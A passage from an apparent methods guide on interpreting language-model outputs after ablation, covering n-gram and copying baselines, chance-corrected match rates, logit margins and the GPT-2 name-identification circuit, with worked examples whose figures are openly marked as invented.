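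A token of the wrong type can still be part of a systematic error. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) describes a network that repeats words sound by sound. Ablating one unit made the network mostly output end-of-sequence markers, starting somewhere between the fourth and eighth positions, so "fishing" lost its last two sounds. The error seemed to depend only on word length. "Stops early" is a more accurate label for it than "degradation".

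A reasonable standard for labelling an output as degradation is to require both a sign of damage on the prompt itself (unusually high entropy or a wrong-type token) and a higher loss on ordinary text. An output with only one of these stays unresolved. The same checks apply to outputs that match a rule. If the ablated model outputs "the" and its loss on ordinary text has doubled, the output is a tie between frequency default and degradation.

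### A worked example

Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The intact model outputs "Mary", so the prompt stays in the set. Suppose that after resampling from a donor whose answer is "Anna", the top token is "John", with normal entropy and almost no change in loss on ordinary text. (All outputs in this example are invented.)

"John" matches three rules: the nearest name, the second name in the opening clause and the name that occurs twice. It doesn't match the first name in that clause, which is "Mary", or the top of the frequency list, which in this example is "the" for all words and "David" for names. It is also neither the accepted answer nor the donor's answer.

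To resolve the tie, the researcher tests the same prompt with the opening names reversed: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". If the ablated model outputs "John" again, the second-name rule fails, because the second name is now "Mary". The first-name rule fits this output but failed on the original prompt. The repeated-name rule and the nearest-name rule both fit both outputs, because in these templates the name that occurs twice is always the nearest one.

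The final label is therefore "nearest or repeated name". Until the researcher tests prompts that separate the two rules, the output counts toward the highest possible rate for each rule but not toward the lowest. Without the repeated-name rule on the list, the output would have looked like a clear case of nearest-token copying.

### Why a forced choice cannot support labels

If the correct answer is "Mary" and the only other candidate is "John", every error is "John" and counts as copying the other name. An ablated model that chose between the two at random would be wrong about half the time, and its 100% copying rate would come from the scoring.

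Zhang and colleagues use more candidates for some tasks, such as 14 argument names for a task on Python documentation and the integers from 0 to 99 for subtraction. Larger sets can distinguish more kinds of error, but they still exclude any output of the wrong type.

Even intact models often rank a token outside the candidate set first. In Xu's name task, OLMoE 1B-7B ranked the right name above the other name on 99.6% of prompts, but the right name was the top token on only 58.6%. On about 41% of prompts, a function word or punctuation mark outranked both names.

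Third tokens also make one of Xu's results on the city task harder to interpret. Before ablation, Pythia 1B ranked the right city above the other one on 73.2% of prompts but output it on only 49.0%. So on about 24% of prompts, the right city ranked above the other city but below some third token. Accuracy rose to 86.4% after ablation, and part of that rise may have come from the model outputting third tokens less often. The model probably also got better at choosing between the two cities, since their average logit difference rose by 1.04.

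A forced choice is still useful for the narrower question of which name the model is most likely to output, given that it outputs a name. This can be reported alongside the label as a separate measurement.

### Hard and soft labels

A label based on the top token is a hard label. A soft label adds up the probability of every token that fits a rule:

P_r(x) = Σ p(k | x; do(S ← a)), summed over k in C_r(x)

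*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) sums the probabilities of words that fit an idiom's figurative meaning and, separately, those of words that fit its literal meaning. It then compares each total before and after an intervention.

Hard and soft labels can disagree. Suppose an ablated model gives "the" a probability of 0.30 and all names together 0.33, with no single name above 0.08 (invented values). The hard label is a frequency default, but the model still gives more probability to names than to "the". It helps to split the probability of a name into two parts:

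p(John) = P(any name) × p(John | any name)

The total probability of all names shows whether the model has become less likely to output a name, and John's share of that total shows whether "John" has gained on the other names. A label that records only the top token can miss both changes.

With soft labels, a large set of tokens collects more probability than a small one, so each total must be compared with the intact model's total for the same set. If the sets overlap, the totals also count some tokens twice.

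Probability also overemphasises changes near a threshold and suppresses changes elsewhere, because it is exponential in the logits, according to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). The paper recommends using several measures, including at least one that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits. The choice of measure can alter a study's conclusions. In the factual recall experiments of *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), probability gave more weight to the last token of the subject than logit difference did.

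The hard label is the better main measure of fallback rates because it records what the model outputs. Soft scores are most useful for explaining ties and near misses.

### Shifts in logits and changes of output

An ablation can weaken an answer without replacing it. The margin of the right answer y is its lead over the strongest alternative:

m(x) = logit of y − max over k ≠ y of the logit of k

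The top token changes only if the ablation gives another token a higher logit. The same shift in logits can therefore change the output on one prompt but not on another where the top token had a larger lead.

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) collected solutions in which a model calculating a determinant wrote a wrong plus or minus sign. They replayed each solution up to that sign and measured the wrong sign's lead over the right one. A flip means that the other sign takes the lead. A flip can correct an error or introduce one. In a related experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, 9 of 42 flips changed a right sign to a wrong one.

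| Model and ablation | Average change in the wrong sign's lead | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B, one attention head | −0.17 | 0 of 147 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, sign information in five MLP layers | −2.52 | 24 of 147 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, sign information in selected MLP layers | −0.32 | 11 of 142 |
| Phi-4-14B, MLP layers and attention combined | −6.70 | 0 |

The head in Qwen appeared to contribute most to the wrong sign. The average lead was 5.19 logits, so a shift of 0.17 was unlikely to change an output. Ablating the selected layers flipped 24 cases, while ablating random sets of five layers flipped an average of 2.1. Phi had the largest shift but no flips, because its wrong signs led by an average of 19.5 logits. In Mistral, a small average shift flipped 11 cases with modest original leads, compared with 4.0 flips for random sets. The measure compares only the two signs, so after a flip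 the other sign may still not be the top token in the vocabulary.

On the name task, too, the logit difference can fall sharply while many predictions stay the same. When Xu ablated the S-Inhibition heads in OLMoE, the average logit difference fell from 3.95 to 0.95, but the share of prompts with the right name on top barely changed. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), patching the full residual stream reduced the logit difference by 123.6% on average, enough to reverse its sign, but flipped only 54.8% of predictions. If the right answer stays on top, the output should keep the label "answer preserved", and the change in logit difference should be stored separately.

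Other studies count changed outputs directly. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) zeroed between 1 and 800 attention heads in StarCoder2 models completing Java code. For each condition, they used 1,000 predictions the intact model had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong. They recorded whether the token changed and, for the originally wrong predictions, whether the new token was correct. They zeroed random heads as a baseline.

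Labelling both the originally correct and the originally wrong predictions reveals repairs as well as losses. On the task of predicting the end of a line, zeroing a small number of selected heads gave the 15-billion-parameter model a net gain of up to 271 correct predictions. When too many heads were removed, every originally correct prediction became wrong and no wrong prediction became right. General damage could produce these counts, but so could a model that now output only a few wrong tokens. Telling the two apart would require examining the new tokens.

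### Tokenisation traps

Tokenizers usually treat "Mary" with and without a leading space as different tokens, so a labeller who compares token IDs can mark a right answer as wrong. Comparing the decoded text with leading spaces removed avoids this. Prompts also need consistent spacing. Xu, for example, put a space before each sequence of days or months so that the first item had the same token form as the later ones.

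When a name spans several tokens, the top token may not identify it. "Mar", for example, could begin "Mary", "Maria" or "Martin". Xu and Zhang et al. both avoid this problem by using only single-token names. Zhang et al. also tested subtraction only on Llama-3.1 8B, because their other models split numbers into digits. Restricting names to single tokens can make labelling harder, though, because these names tend to be common and a copied name is therefore more likely to match the frequency list as well. The alternative is to let the ablated model finish the word and then label the whole word.

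Several words can also be right, and not only in the agreement task. In the prompt about the drink, for example, "her" could refer to Mary. Before seeing the outputs, the researcher has to decide which words to accept. "The" is harder to label, because the model may produce it simply as a common word or as the start of "the city of Paris". Generating a few more tokens with the ablation still in place usually shows which it is.

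Two tokens can have the same logit, especially when the model runs at low numerical precision. Zhang and colleagues break ties by choosing the token with the lowest ID. In GPT-2's tokenizer, low IDs tend to belong to common tokens, so this convention slightly favours frequency defaults. Recording both tokens and testing each against the rules removes the bias.

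## Building heuristic baselines and correcting for chance

A wrong output can match a heuristic by chance. If a prompt contains three names and an ablated model picks one of the two wrong ones at random, about half of its errors will look like nearest-token copying. To tell whether the model is really falling back on a heuristic, a researcher needs a rule that gives one prediction per prompt and an estimate of how often a model that doesn't follow the rule would match it anyway.

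### Heuristics as rules

A heuristic baseline is a function h that takes the tokens of a prompt, x₁ to x_T, and returns one token. The nearest-token baseline returns the last token that belongs to a list E of eligible tokens, such as names:

h_nearest(x) = x_j, where j is the largest position with x_j in E

The other baselines are just as easy to write down, but some of them need counts from a large body of text (a corpus).

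| Baseline | Token it returns | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest eligible token | The last token in the prompt that is on the list E | The list E |
| Positional choice | The item in one fixed slot, such as the first | The list E and the position of each slot |
| Most repeated item | The eligible token that occurs most often in the prompt | The list E |
| Unigram | The most common token in the corpus | Counts of single tokens |
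| Bigram | The token that most often follows the prompt's last token | Counts of token pairs |
| Longer n-gram | The token that most often follows the prompt's last few tokens | Counts of longer sequences |
| Most common answer | The most frequent answer to questions of this type | Counts of each possible answer |

A baseline sometimes has no single prediction. For example, if two items each occur twice, the rule that predicts the most-repeated item has a tie, and dropping the prompt for that rule is safer than breaking the tie arbitrarily. In the agreement task, the nearest noun determines a grammatical number rather than a specific word, so the baseline should return "singular" or "plural" and the researcher should score the output by its grammatical number.

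The counts for the last baseline should come from a corpus or another outside source. If the researcher takes them from the ablated model's own outputs, the "most common answer" will match those outputs by construction.

### Counting n-grams

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. The unigram baseline returns the same token for every prompt, and the bigram baseline depends only on the last token. Longer n-grams use more of the prompt but soon run out of data, because most long sequences in a new prompt never occur in the corpus. The usual remedy is backoff, which shortens the sequence from the left until it finds a match:

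h_backoff(x) = argmax_t count(x_{T−k+1} ... x_T t)

Here k is the largest number of final tokens, up to a limit M, that occur together in the corpus. For the prompt about Mary and John, if "John gave a drink to" does not occur in the corpus, the rule might use "a drink to" instead.

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) uses a larger family of rules. A rule keeps each context token, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard. For a context ending in "the tired dog", one rule looks up the full phrase, another looks up "the dog", and a third pools every phrase of the form "the ... dog", including "the brown dog" and "the furry dog". With up to seven tokens of context, this gives 378 distinct rules.

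A researcher can also count n-grams within the prompt itself, which requires no corpus. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, define such an estimator. In simplified notation:

p_k(t | x) = (number of times t follows an earlier copy of the last k − 1 tokens) / (number of earlier copies)

With k = 2, the rule looks for earlier copies of the last token. The prompt about the drink ends in "to", which also occurs in "went to the store", so the rule predicts "the". A corpus bigram could easily predict "the" too. An ablated model that outputs "the" here may therefore be using general word frequencies or copying a pattern from the prompt. A researcher whose baselines don't include copying would label every such output a frequency default.

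### Closed training data

Ideally, the counts come from the text the model was trained on, but many developers do not release it. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, for example, although other researchers built an open approximation called OpenWebText.

N-gram counts from a corpus other than the model's training corpus may be good enough for a baseline. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) used n-gram frequencies to predict the probabilities that models gave to words. Replacing counts from the model's own training corpus with counts from another (OpenWebText for The Pile, and the reverse) changed the results very little.

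That test covered common words in ordinary English sentences, though, and measured how well frequencies predict probabilities. A baseline has to identify the single most common continuation, which may differ between two corpora when the sequence is rare. A cautious researcher could count in two public corpora and keep only the prompts whose top token is the same in both. Michaelov and colleagues counted whole words because their models split text differently, but for a study of one model it makes more sense to count tokens, using that model's tokenizer on the corpus.

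Another option, which needs no corpus, is to give the intact model only the last few tokens of the prompt and use its prediction as the baseline. Nguyen uses this kind of shortened context for a different purpose, to detect overfitting. However, a model may treat an isolated "to" as the start of a document, so its prediction can differ from the true bigram.

### How well n-gram rules describe intact models

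Frequency baselines are of little use unless language models sometimes behave like n-gram rules. Nguyen tested whether they do on a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, simple children's stories written by GPT-4. For each prediction in 100 new stories (around 22,000 tokens), Nguyen found the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's and checked whether the rule and the model had the same top token. The table gives the percentage of matches.

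| Rules | 1 token of context | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all rules, chosen for each prediction | 30.0 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 78.0 |
| Best of the plain n-gram rules, chosen for each prediction | 30.0 | 52.2 | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| Backoff, one fixed rule | 30.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 56.7 |

A slightly different measure of closeness raises the best figure to 79%, and for a larger model trained on Wikipedia it is 68%. In some of the matches, the model and the rule make the same wrong prediction. For example, after "Roxy loved to", the story continues with "climb", but both the model and the closest rule predicted "play".

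Nguyen chose the rule after seeing the model's prediction, so the 78% means only that some rule out of 378 usually fits. Nguyen calls this a description rather than an explanation. The last two rows show how much choosing afterwards adds. Both use plain n-grams with up to seven tokens of context, but picking the best length afterwards gives 65.6%, while fixing the choice in advance gives 56.7%. The fixed rule is the one to copy for a fallback study, because the researcher has to settle the rules before looking at the ablated model's outputs.

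A plain bigram rule already matches 30% of the intact model's predictions (first column), because the most common next word is often a reasonable one. The same match rate in an ablated model would therefore not be evidence that it had fallen back on bigrams.

### N-gram phases in training

The most direct evidence that models follow frequencies, and don't just happen to agree with them, comes from early in training. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained GPT-2, BERT and two versions of the LSTM, an older recurrent network. They compared each model's predictions with word frequencies at about 200 points in training. The predictions of all four models first moved towards the unigram distribution, then away from it and towards the bigram distribution, and finally away from both.

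Early in training, the models' probability for the rare word "lollipop" shifted towards its raw frequency, even though this made their predictions worse than random guessing. Getting better at predicting text would not by itself explain this shift.

Later work has extended the finding to longer n-grams and other kinds of model. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, 2024) trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters. It learned bigrams first, then common longer n-grams, and then a circuit that copies patterns from earlier in the text. Varre and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for such stages. In a simplified transformer trained on synthetic sequences, the training signal almost vanishes at solutions that use too short a context, so training can stall there for a long time before it moves on.

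In the broadest test so far, Michaelov and colleagues examined 1,418 saved versions of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models were transformers, Mamba and RWKV, although the Mamba and RWKV models were small and only briefly trained. In all of them, the correlation with unigram probabilities peaked first during training, followed by bigrams and so on up to 5-grams. At its best fit, a regression on three predictors (unigram probability, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context) explained 86% to 98% of the variation in word probabilities. The fit then declined but stayed at or above 50%, even for the largest models.

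Similarity in meaning is worth adding as a baseline, because an ablated model might output a word that is merely related to the prompt. Michaelov and colleagues found that similarity still predicted the models' probabilities after they accounted for the n-grams.

The n-gram predictions from earlier in training still affect models late in training. Michaelov and colleagues found that these models gave frequent words more probability than 5-gram counts would imply. But none of this proves that a trained model returns to an earlier phase when a circuit is ablated.

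In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched fully trained models of up to a billion parameters for a small set of parameters that would reproduce bigram predictions when all the others, apart from the embeddings and normalisation, were set to zero. In Pythia 1B, the best set's per-token losses had a correlation of 0.987 with those of a true bigram model, compared with 0.632 for the full model. About 10 million parameters were enough whatever the size of the model, and removing them severely damaged its performance.

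Chang and Bergen's search also produced high correlations in randomly initialised models, particularly after they inserted trained embeddings, so a high correlation may partly reflect the search itself. The correlations were lower than in trained models, though. If the subnetwork does drive basic predictions, the effect of an ablation should depend on how much of the subnetwork it removes, which can be tested. In Pythia 1B, 82.1% of the subnetwork's parameters are in MLP layers, with the largest share in the first one. Ablating a few late attention heads would leave most of the subnetwork intact, so the model could plausibly default to bigram predictions, whereas ablating the first MLP layer would remove much of it and seems more likely to cause general degradation.

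### Contrast prompts

Even a good set of baselines is useless on prompts where they all predict the same token. Contrast prompts avoid this. The recipe is the same for any task:

1. Write more candidate prompts than the study needs.
2. Run every baseline on every prompt, and put the predictions in a table next to the right answer.
3. Drop prompts on which any two baselines agree, or on which a baseline gives the right answer.
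4. Rotate the words so that each one fills every role equally often.
5. Run the intact model and drop the prompts it gets wrong.

An artificial task might use prompts such as "Lena packed a coat, a scarf, a hat, a hat and a belt. The second thing she packed was the", where the right answer is "scarf".

| Items in order | Right answer | Nearest | First | Most repeated | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
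| hat, scarf, hat, belt | scarf | belt | hat | hat | No: first = most repeated |
| coat, scarf, hat, hat | scarf | hat | coat | hat | No: nearest = most repeated |
| belt, hat, hat, scarf | hat | scarf | belt | hat | No: most repeated = right answer |
| coat, scarf, hat, hat, belt | scarf | belt | coat | hat | Yes |

All four prompts end in "the", so the bigram baseline returns the same word for each, perhaps "first" or "same". That word is not in any of the lists, so it doesn't conflict with the other baselines.

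The fourth step is necessary because "hat" may be a more common word than "belt". If "hat" were always the repeated item, a preference for common words would look like a preference for repeated ones. Four words can fill the four roles (right answer, nearest, first and most repeated) in 24 ways, and using all 24 puts each word in each role equally often.

It is sometimes impossible to separate every pair of baselines. In that case, the researcher can calculate how often each pair agrees:

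overlap(r, s) = (1/n) Σ 1[h_r(x) = h_s(x)]

An overlap of 1 means that the data cannot distinguish the two rules.

Dropping prompts leaves a set that is less typical of ordinary text, where the nearest item is often both the right one and the most common. A fallback rate from contrast prompts shows which rule best describes the ablated model when the rules conflict, but not how often that rule would determine the output in normal use.

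### The chance-corrected match rate

Suppose that an ablated model follows a rule on a share f of the prompts, and that its other outputs match the rule by accident with probability e. The observed match rate o is then:

o = f + (1 − f)e

Solving for f gives the chance-corrected match rate:

f = (o − e) / (1 − e)

The corrected rate is 0 if the rule matches only as often as expected by chance, 1 if it always matches, and negative if it matches less often than expected. An observed rate of 60% gives a corrected rate of 0.2 if the expected rate is 50%, but 0.56 if the expected rate is 10%.

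We can read f as the share of outputs that the rule produces only if the model either follows the rule or guesses on each prompt, as the first equation assumes. Real models probably don't work this way. Several weak tendencies may combine on each prompt, in which case f is better read as a measure of how far the match rate exceeds chance.

### A precedent from a lesioned reading network

Researchers compared the errors of damaged networks with chance long before transformers existed. In *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, Hinton and Shallice (1991) wanted to explain deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. Patients sometimes read a word as another with a related meaning, such as "river" as "ocean", and also confuse words that look alike.

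*Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes the experiment in detail. Hinton and Shallice trained a small network to convert the letters of 40 short words into 68 features of meaning, such as "soft" or "found on farms". They then removed some of its units or connections, or added noise to the connection weights. The damaged network's output rarely matched a word's meaning exactly, so they counted it as a response only if it was close enough to one word's meaning and clearly closer to that meaning than to any other word's. They counted everything else as an omission, much like an unresolved output in a fallback study.

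Wrong responses were sorted by simple rules. An error was visual if the response and the correct word shared at least one letter in the same position, semantic if they belonged to the same category (such as animals or foods), mixed if both were true, and "other" if neither was. Reading "cat" as "cot" is a visual error, as "dog" a semantic error, as "rat" a mixed error, and as "mug" an "other" error.

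The rules are loose, so many errors would fit them by chance. Of all possible pairs of different words, 36% looked alike by this definition, 18% shared a category and 6.2% did both. A network that responded with random words would make purely visual errors about 30% of the time, purely semantic errors 12%, mixed errors 6% and other errors 52%. Hinton and Shallice compared the ratio of each error type to the "other" errors with the ratio expected from random responses. All three types were more common than expected by chance for every kind of damage except one, which was the kind that affected the network least.

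They handled overlapping labels in a way that a fallback study can copy. Some visual errors will also share a category by luck, and some semantic errors will also look alike. If V and S are the rates of purely visual and purely semantic errors, and v and s are the chance rates of 0.36 and 0.18, luck alone should produce mixed errors at a rate of at most about:

M = V · s/(1 − s) + S · v/(1 − v)

If each type had a rate of 10%, M would be about 7.8%. For all but one kind of damage, the network made more mixed errors than this formula predicts. The same comparison works for outputs that match two heuristics after an ablation. If these outputs are no more frequent than the formula predicts, they are no evidence that the two heuristics reinforce each other.

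Raw match rates can mislead when chance levels differ, as they do for the omissions. After one kind of damage to an early part of the network, 48.3% of the omitted outputs were closest to the right one of the five categories, and 49.0% were closest to the right one of the eight words within that category. Chance is 20% for the category match and 12.5% for the word match, so these nearly equal rates become 0.35 and 0.42 after correction.

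Hinton and Shallice also found that damage to almost any part of the network produced the characteristic mixture of errors, so the mixture alone is weak evidence of which part was damaged. One kind of damage left the network much better at reading words for foods (75% correct) than words in any other category (34% at most), but this did not happen in a second network that they trained from different random starting weights. A striking fallback in a single language model could likewise be an accident of training.

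### Three estimates of the expected rate

The formula for f is simple, but the result depends heavily on the value of e.

#### Uniform choice

If the ablated model chooses at random from K equally likely wrong candidates, a rule that predicts one of them will match its output with probability 1/K. In the packing task, each contrast prompt has three wrong items, so e = 1/3 for the errors. This estimate is reasonable for a forced choice, or when almost every output is an item from the prompt.

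Calculating the chance rate e by assuming uniform choice doesn't work for the whole vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so e is almost zero and almost any match looks significant. Even a badly damaged model doesn't choose tokens uniformly, because some are far more common than others.

#### Shuffled prompts

The second method keeps the ablated model's outputs but pairs each one with the rule's prediction for a different, randomly chosen prompt. The average match rate over many shuffles approaches:

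e = Σ_t p(t) q(t)

p(t) is the share of outputs that are token t, and q(t) is the share of prompts for which the rule predicts t. With this value of e, the corrected rate is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters. It corrects for matches that arise because the model and the rule often produce the same common words.

Shuffling fails for any rule that always predicts the same token. If the unigram rule predicts "the" for every prompt, shuffling its predictions changes nothing. The expected rate then equals the observed rate, so the corrected rate is zero even if the ablated model outputs "the" 90% of the time.

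Shuffling predictions across prompts can underestimate chance for copying rules. A name predicted for one prompt usually doesn't occur in the next, so the shuffled match rate is low, and a model that picked items from the current prompt at random would easily exceed it. Shuffling the slots within each prompt, so that the rule points to a random wrong item, fixes this and gives about the same chance rate as picking one of the prompt's items uniformly.

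#### Matched random ablations

The third method uses the match rate among errors the model makes after the researcher ablates random sets of components. The researcher pools the errors from many of these control sets and calculates the share that match the rule. Pooling prevents a control set with two errors from counting as much as one with two hundred.

This is the only one of the three methods that shows what damage does to this particular model. It is also the strictest in one respect, because if the model tends to copy the nearest token after any damage, the control rate will be high and the corrected rate close to zero, even though the ablated model does copy. The corrected rate measures how much more copying results from removing the circuit than from removing other components. Hinton and Shallice's network would probably have shown little excess, since damage almost anywhere produced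 similar errors.

Matching the control sets on damage as well as size, as Gong and colleagues did, helps to produce enough errors for a stable estimate.

The uniform and random-ablation estimates are worth reporting together. The uniform estimate indicates whether the outputs follow the rule at all, and the random-ablation estimate indicates whether that is specific to the circuit.

### A worked example

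Suppose a researcher tests the packing task on 480 contrast prompts (20 sets of four words, each in all 24 arrangements). All the numbers here are invented.

The intact model gets 440 prompts right and 40 wrong, and it outputs the nearest item on 24 of those 40. After the ablation, it outputs the nearest item on 214 of the 480 prompts, but 30 of those 214 are prompts that the intact model got wrong. The ablation may have caused few or none of those 30 outputs, so the researcher excludes all 40 prompts.

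On the remaining 440 prompts, the ablated model gives 170 right answers and makes 270 errors:

| Wrong output | Number | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest item | 184 | 68.1% |
| First item | 32 | 11.9% |
| Most repeated item | 30 | 11.1% |
| Anything else | 24 | 8.9% |

The researcher also ablates 20 matched random sets. On average, each produces 120 errors on the same 440 prompts, and 54 of these are the nearest item, or 45%. Shuffling the predictions between prompts gives a match rate of 9%. The corrected rates for nearest-token copying are:

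| Method | Expected rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice among three wrong items | 33.3% | 0.52 |
| Shuffled prompts | 9% | 0.65 |
| Matched random ablations | 45% | 0.42 |

The shuffled estimate is the most generous because, as noted earlier, the nearest item in one prompt is often missing from another. The random ablations are more informative. They show that any damage makes this model somewhat more likely to output the nearest item, but that removing the circuit has a considerably larger effect.

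With a uniform choice, the corrected rate for the first item is −0.32. This does not show that the model avoids first items, because the model outputs the nearest item in so many of its errors that the rate for every other rule must fall below one third.

The rate of nearest-item outputs also depends on the denominator. As a share of all 440 prompts, these outputs rise from about 12% after the random ablations to 42% after the circuit ablation, partly because the circuit ablation causes more errors. Using only the errors as the denominator, as in the table of corrected rates, removes this effect. But it introduces a smaller problem, because the prompts that the model gets wrong after one ablation may be harder than those it gets wrong after another. A useful check is to compare match rates on the prompts that the model gets wrong after both ablations.

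If the 270 errors were independent, the observed rate of 68.1% would have a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. Dividing by 1 − e = 0.55 gives a standard error of about 0.05 for the corrected rate of 0.42, or a 95% interval from roughly 0.32 to 0.52. The true uncertainty is larger because the 24 arrangements of the same four words are not independent and the control rate is also an estimate. Resampling whole word sets and control sets, rather than single prompts, accounts for both.

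### Error consistency

The same correction can show whether two systems fail on the same prompts, which is called error consistency. The two systems might be the model under zero ablation and under mean ablation. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their errors are unrelated, they should both be right or both be wrong on a share of prompts equal to:

e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Suppose the model's accuracy is 40% after each ablation (another invented figure). If the errors were unrelated, the expected agreement would be 52%. If the observed agreement is 80%, the error consistency is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.58. The model then fails on largely the same prompts after either ablation, though not necessarily with the same wrong tokens.

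This correction matters most when accuracy is high. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the published name circuit and the full GPT-2 small made the same choice on roughly 98.8% of prompts. The full model was right 99.1% of the time, and the circuit's accuracy works out at about 99.4%, so the two would agree on about 98.5% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. Correcting for this gives an error consistency of a little under 0.2.

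## Name identification and other choices among items in the prompt

In the name task, the right answer and the most likely wrong one both appear in the prompt, and researchers know fairly well which heads in GPT-2 small favor one over the other. We can therefore predict what the model should output when each step of the circuit is removed. Researchers have tested few of these predictions by checking the model's top token, but several experiments come close to doing so.

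### What removing each step should leave

The circuit contains three classes of head besides the Duplicate Token Heads, S-Inhibition Heads, Name Movers and backups described earlier. Two Previous Token Heads mark the word after the first "John". At the second "John", four Induction Heads use that mark to detect that the name is repeated and locate its first occurrence. Two Negative Name Movers lower the logits of the names they attend to.

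Wang and colleagues isolated the circuit by replacing every head outside it with its average, then removed each class of heads from the circuit. The table shows the average logit difference that remained. The third column is an expectation based on what the heads do.

| Heads ablated | What the circuit loses | Name it should favour | Logit difference left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | "Mary" | 2.62 |
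| 2 Previous Token Heads | Part of the information about where "John" first occurred | "Mary", less strongly | 1.31 |
| 4 Induction Heads | Part of the signal that "John" is a repeat | "Mary", less strongly | 0.97 |
| 3 Duplicate Token Heads | Another part of that signal | "Mary", less strongly | 0.60 |
| 4 S-Inhibition Heads | Whatever steers the movers away from "John" | Neither | 0.24 |
| 3 Name Movers | The main copying step | "Mary", through the backups | 2.11 |
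| 2 Negative Name Movers | Opposition to the copied name | "Mary", more strongly | 4.07 |

The starting value of 2.62 is lower than the 3.10 that the circuit's 87% faithfulness implies, so the rows are best compared with one another.

None of the values is negative. On average, removing the S-Inhibition Heads leaves the two names about level rather than making the circuit favour "John". If the Name Mover Heads then copy either name at random, a forced choice between them will give "John" about half the time. A researcher would need to find "John" on clearly more than half of the prompts before calling that name a fallback.

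The average preference reverses when Wang and colleagues ablate MLP layers. Removing all of them except the first leaves a logit difference of −1.1, and removing only the first has a similar effect. The first MLP layer processes every token, though, so general damage to the model is a likely cause of the reversal.

With the three Name Movers and six of the backups gone, the isolated circuit still had a logit difference of 0.81. Removing the copying step altogether should instead make both names less likely, and "the", "her" or a common name more likely. A logit difference between "Mary" and "John" cannot show this change.

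### Name and position in the inhibition signal

The S-Inhibition Heads send the Name Mover Heads both the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first mention. The identity signal makes the Name Mover Heads attend less to "John" wherever it occurs, while the position signal makes them attend less to that position, whatever name is there.

Wang and colleagues separated position information from identity information by inserting the heads' outputs from donor prompts. Swapping the order of the opening names in the donor prompt inverts the position information. Using unrelated names removes the identity information, and making Mary the repeated name can invert it. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

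| Name in the inserted signal | Original position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| "John" | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| "Mary" | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these values well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99n

Here p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the inverted one, and n is 1 for "John", 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for "Mary". Position therefore matters more than twice as much as identity. The position seems to be relative, meaning the distance between the two mentions of the name, because donors with longer openings left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56).

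The donor check described earlier can miss this effect. If a donor prompt about Paul and Anna lists the repeated name in the same place as the original prompt, the model still prefers "Mary" by 2.45 on average. If the donor lists the names in the opposite order, the model prefers "John" by 1.96. The donor caused this preference, but comparing the output with the donor's answer wouldn't reveal it, because "John" isn't that answer. A researcher who resamples these heads should record the donor's name order as well as its answer, and use both orders equally often.

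### Backup heads and copy suppression

When the Name Movers are ablated, self-repair keeps the correct name ahead, but the backup heads behave differently from one another. Of the four that don't closely resemble Name Movers, two attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both, which should keep both names likely without helping to choose between them. A third attends more to the first "John" and copies it. The main text of Wang and colleagues' paper describes the fourth as copying the second "John", but the appendix describes it as attending to that name and lowering its logit.

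These last two heads are not a reason to expect "John" as the fallback. Wang and colleagues picked all eight heads because they pushed the output towards "Mary" over "John" once the Name Movers were removed. Even the head that copies the first "John" seems to help on balance, since removing it from the isolated circuit lowered the logit difference from 1.37 to 0.95. The description of that head is probably incomplete.

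The Negative Name Movers puzzled researchers for a while because they work against the right answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, explain one of them, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, as a check on naive copying:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they favour "love".
2. The head detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
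3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

To find out how much of the head's work this accounts for, they deleted everything else that the head does and measured how far the model's predictions on ordinary web text moved, using KL divergence. They compared this with the shift from ablating the head's direct effect on the output completely:

share explained = 1 − (shift with only copy suppression kept) / (shift with the head's direct effect ablated)

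The result was 76.9%. In the name task, earlier layers predict "Mary", so the head lowers the score of the right answer, though not by enough to change it. This also accounts for some self-repair, because the head has less to suppress when the Name Movers stop predicting "Mary". McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task to this mechanism.

On ordinary text, ablating such a head should make nearest-token copying more common. In one example, which mentions a university in Beijing, the text continues with "Northeastern", but without the head the model would lean towards repeating "Beijing". In the name task, the expected effect depends on the model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* reports that the negative head in GPT-2 medium attends only to the second "John", lowers the logit for "John", and contributes more to the logit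 difference than any other head. Ablating it should favour "John", whereas ablating its counterpart in GPT-2 small should favour "Mary".

### Prompts that separate the copying rules

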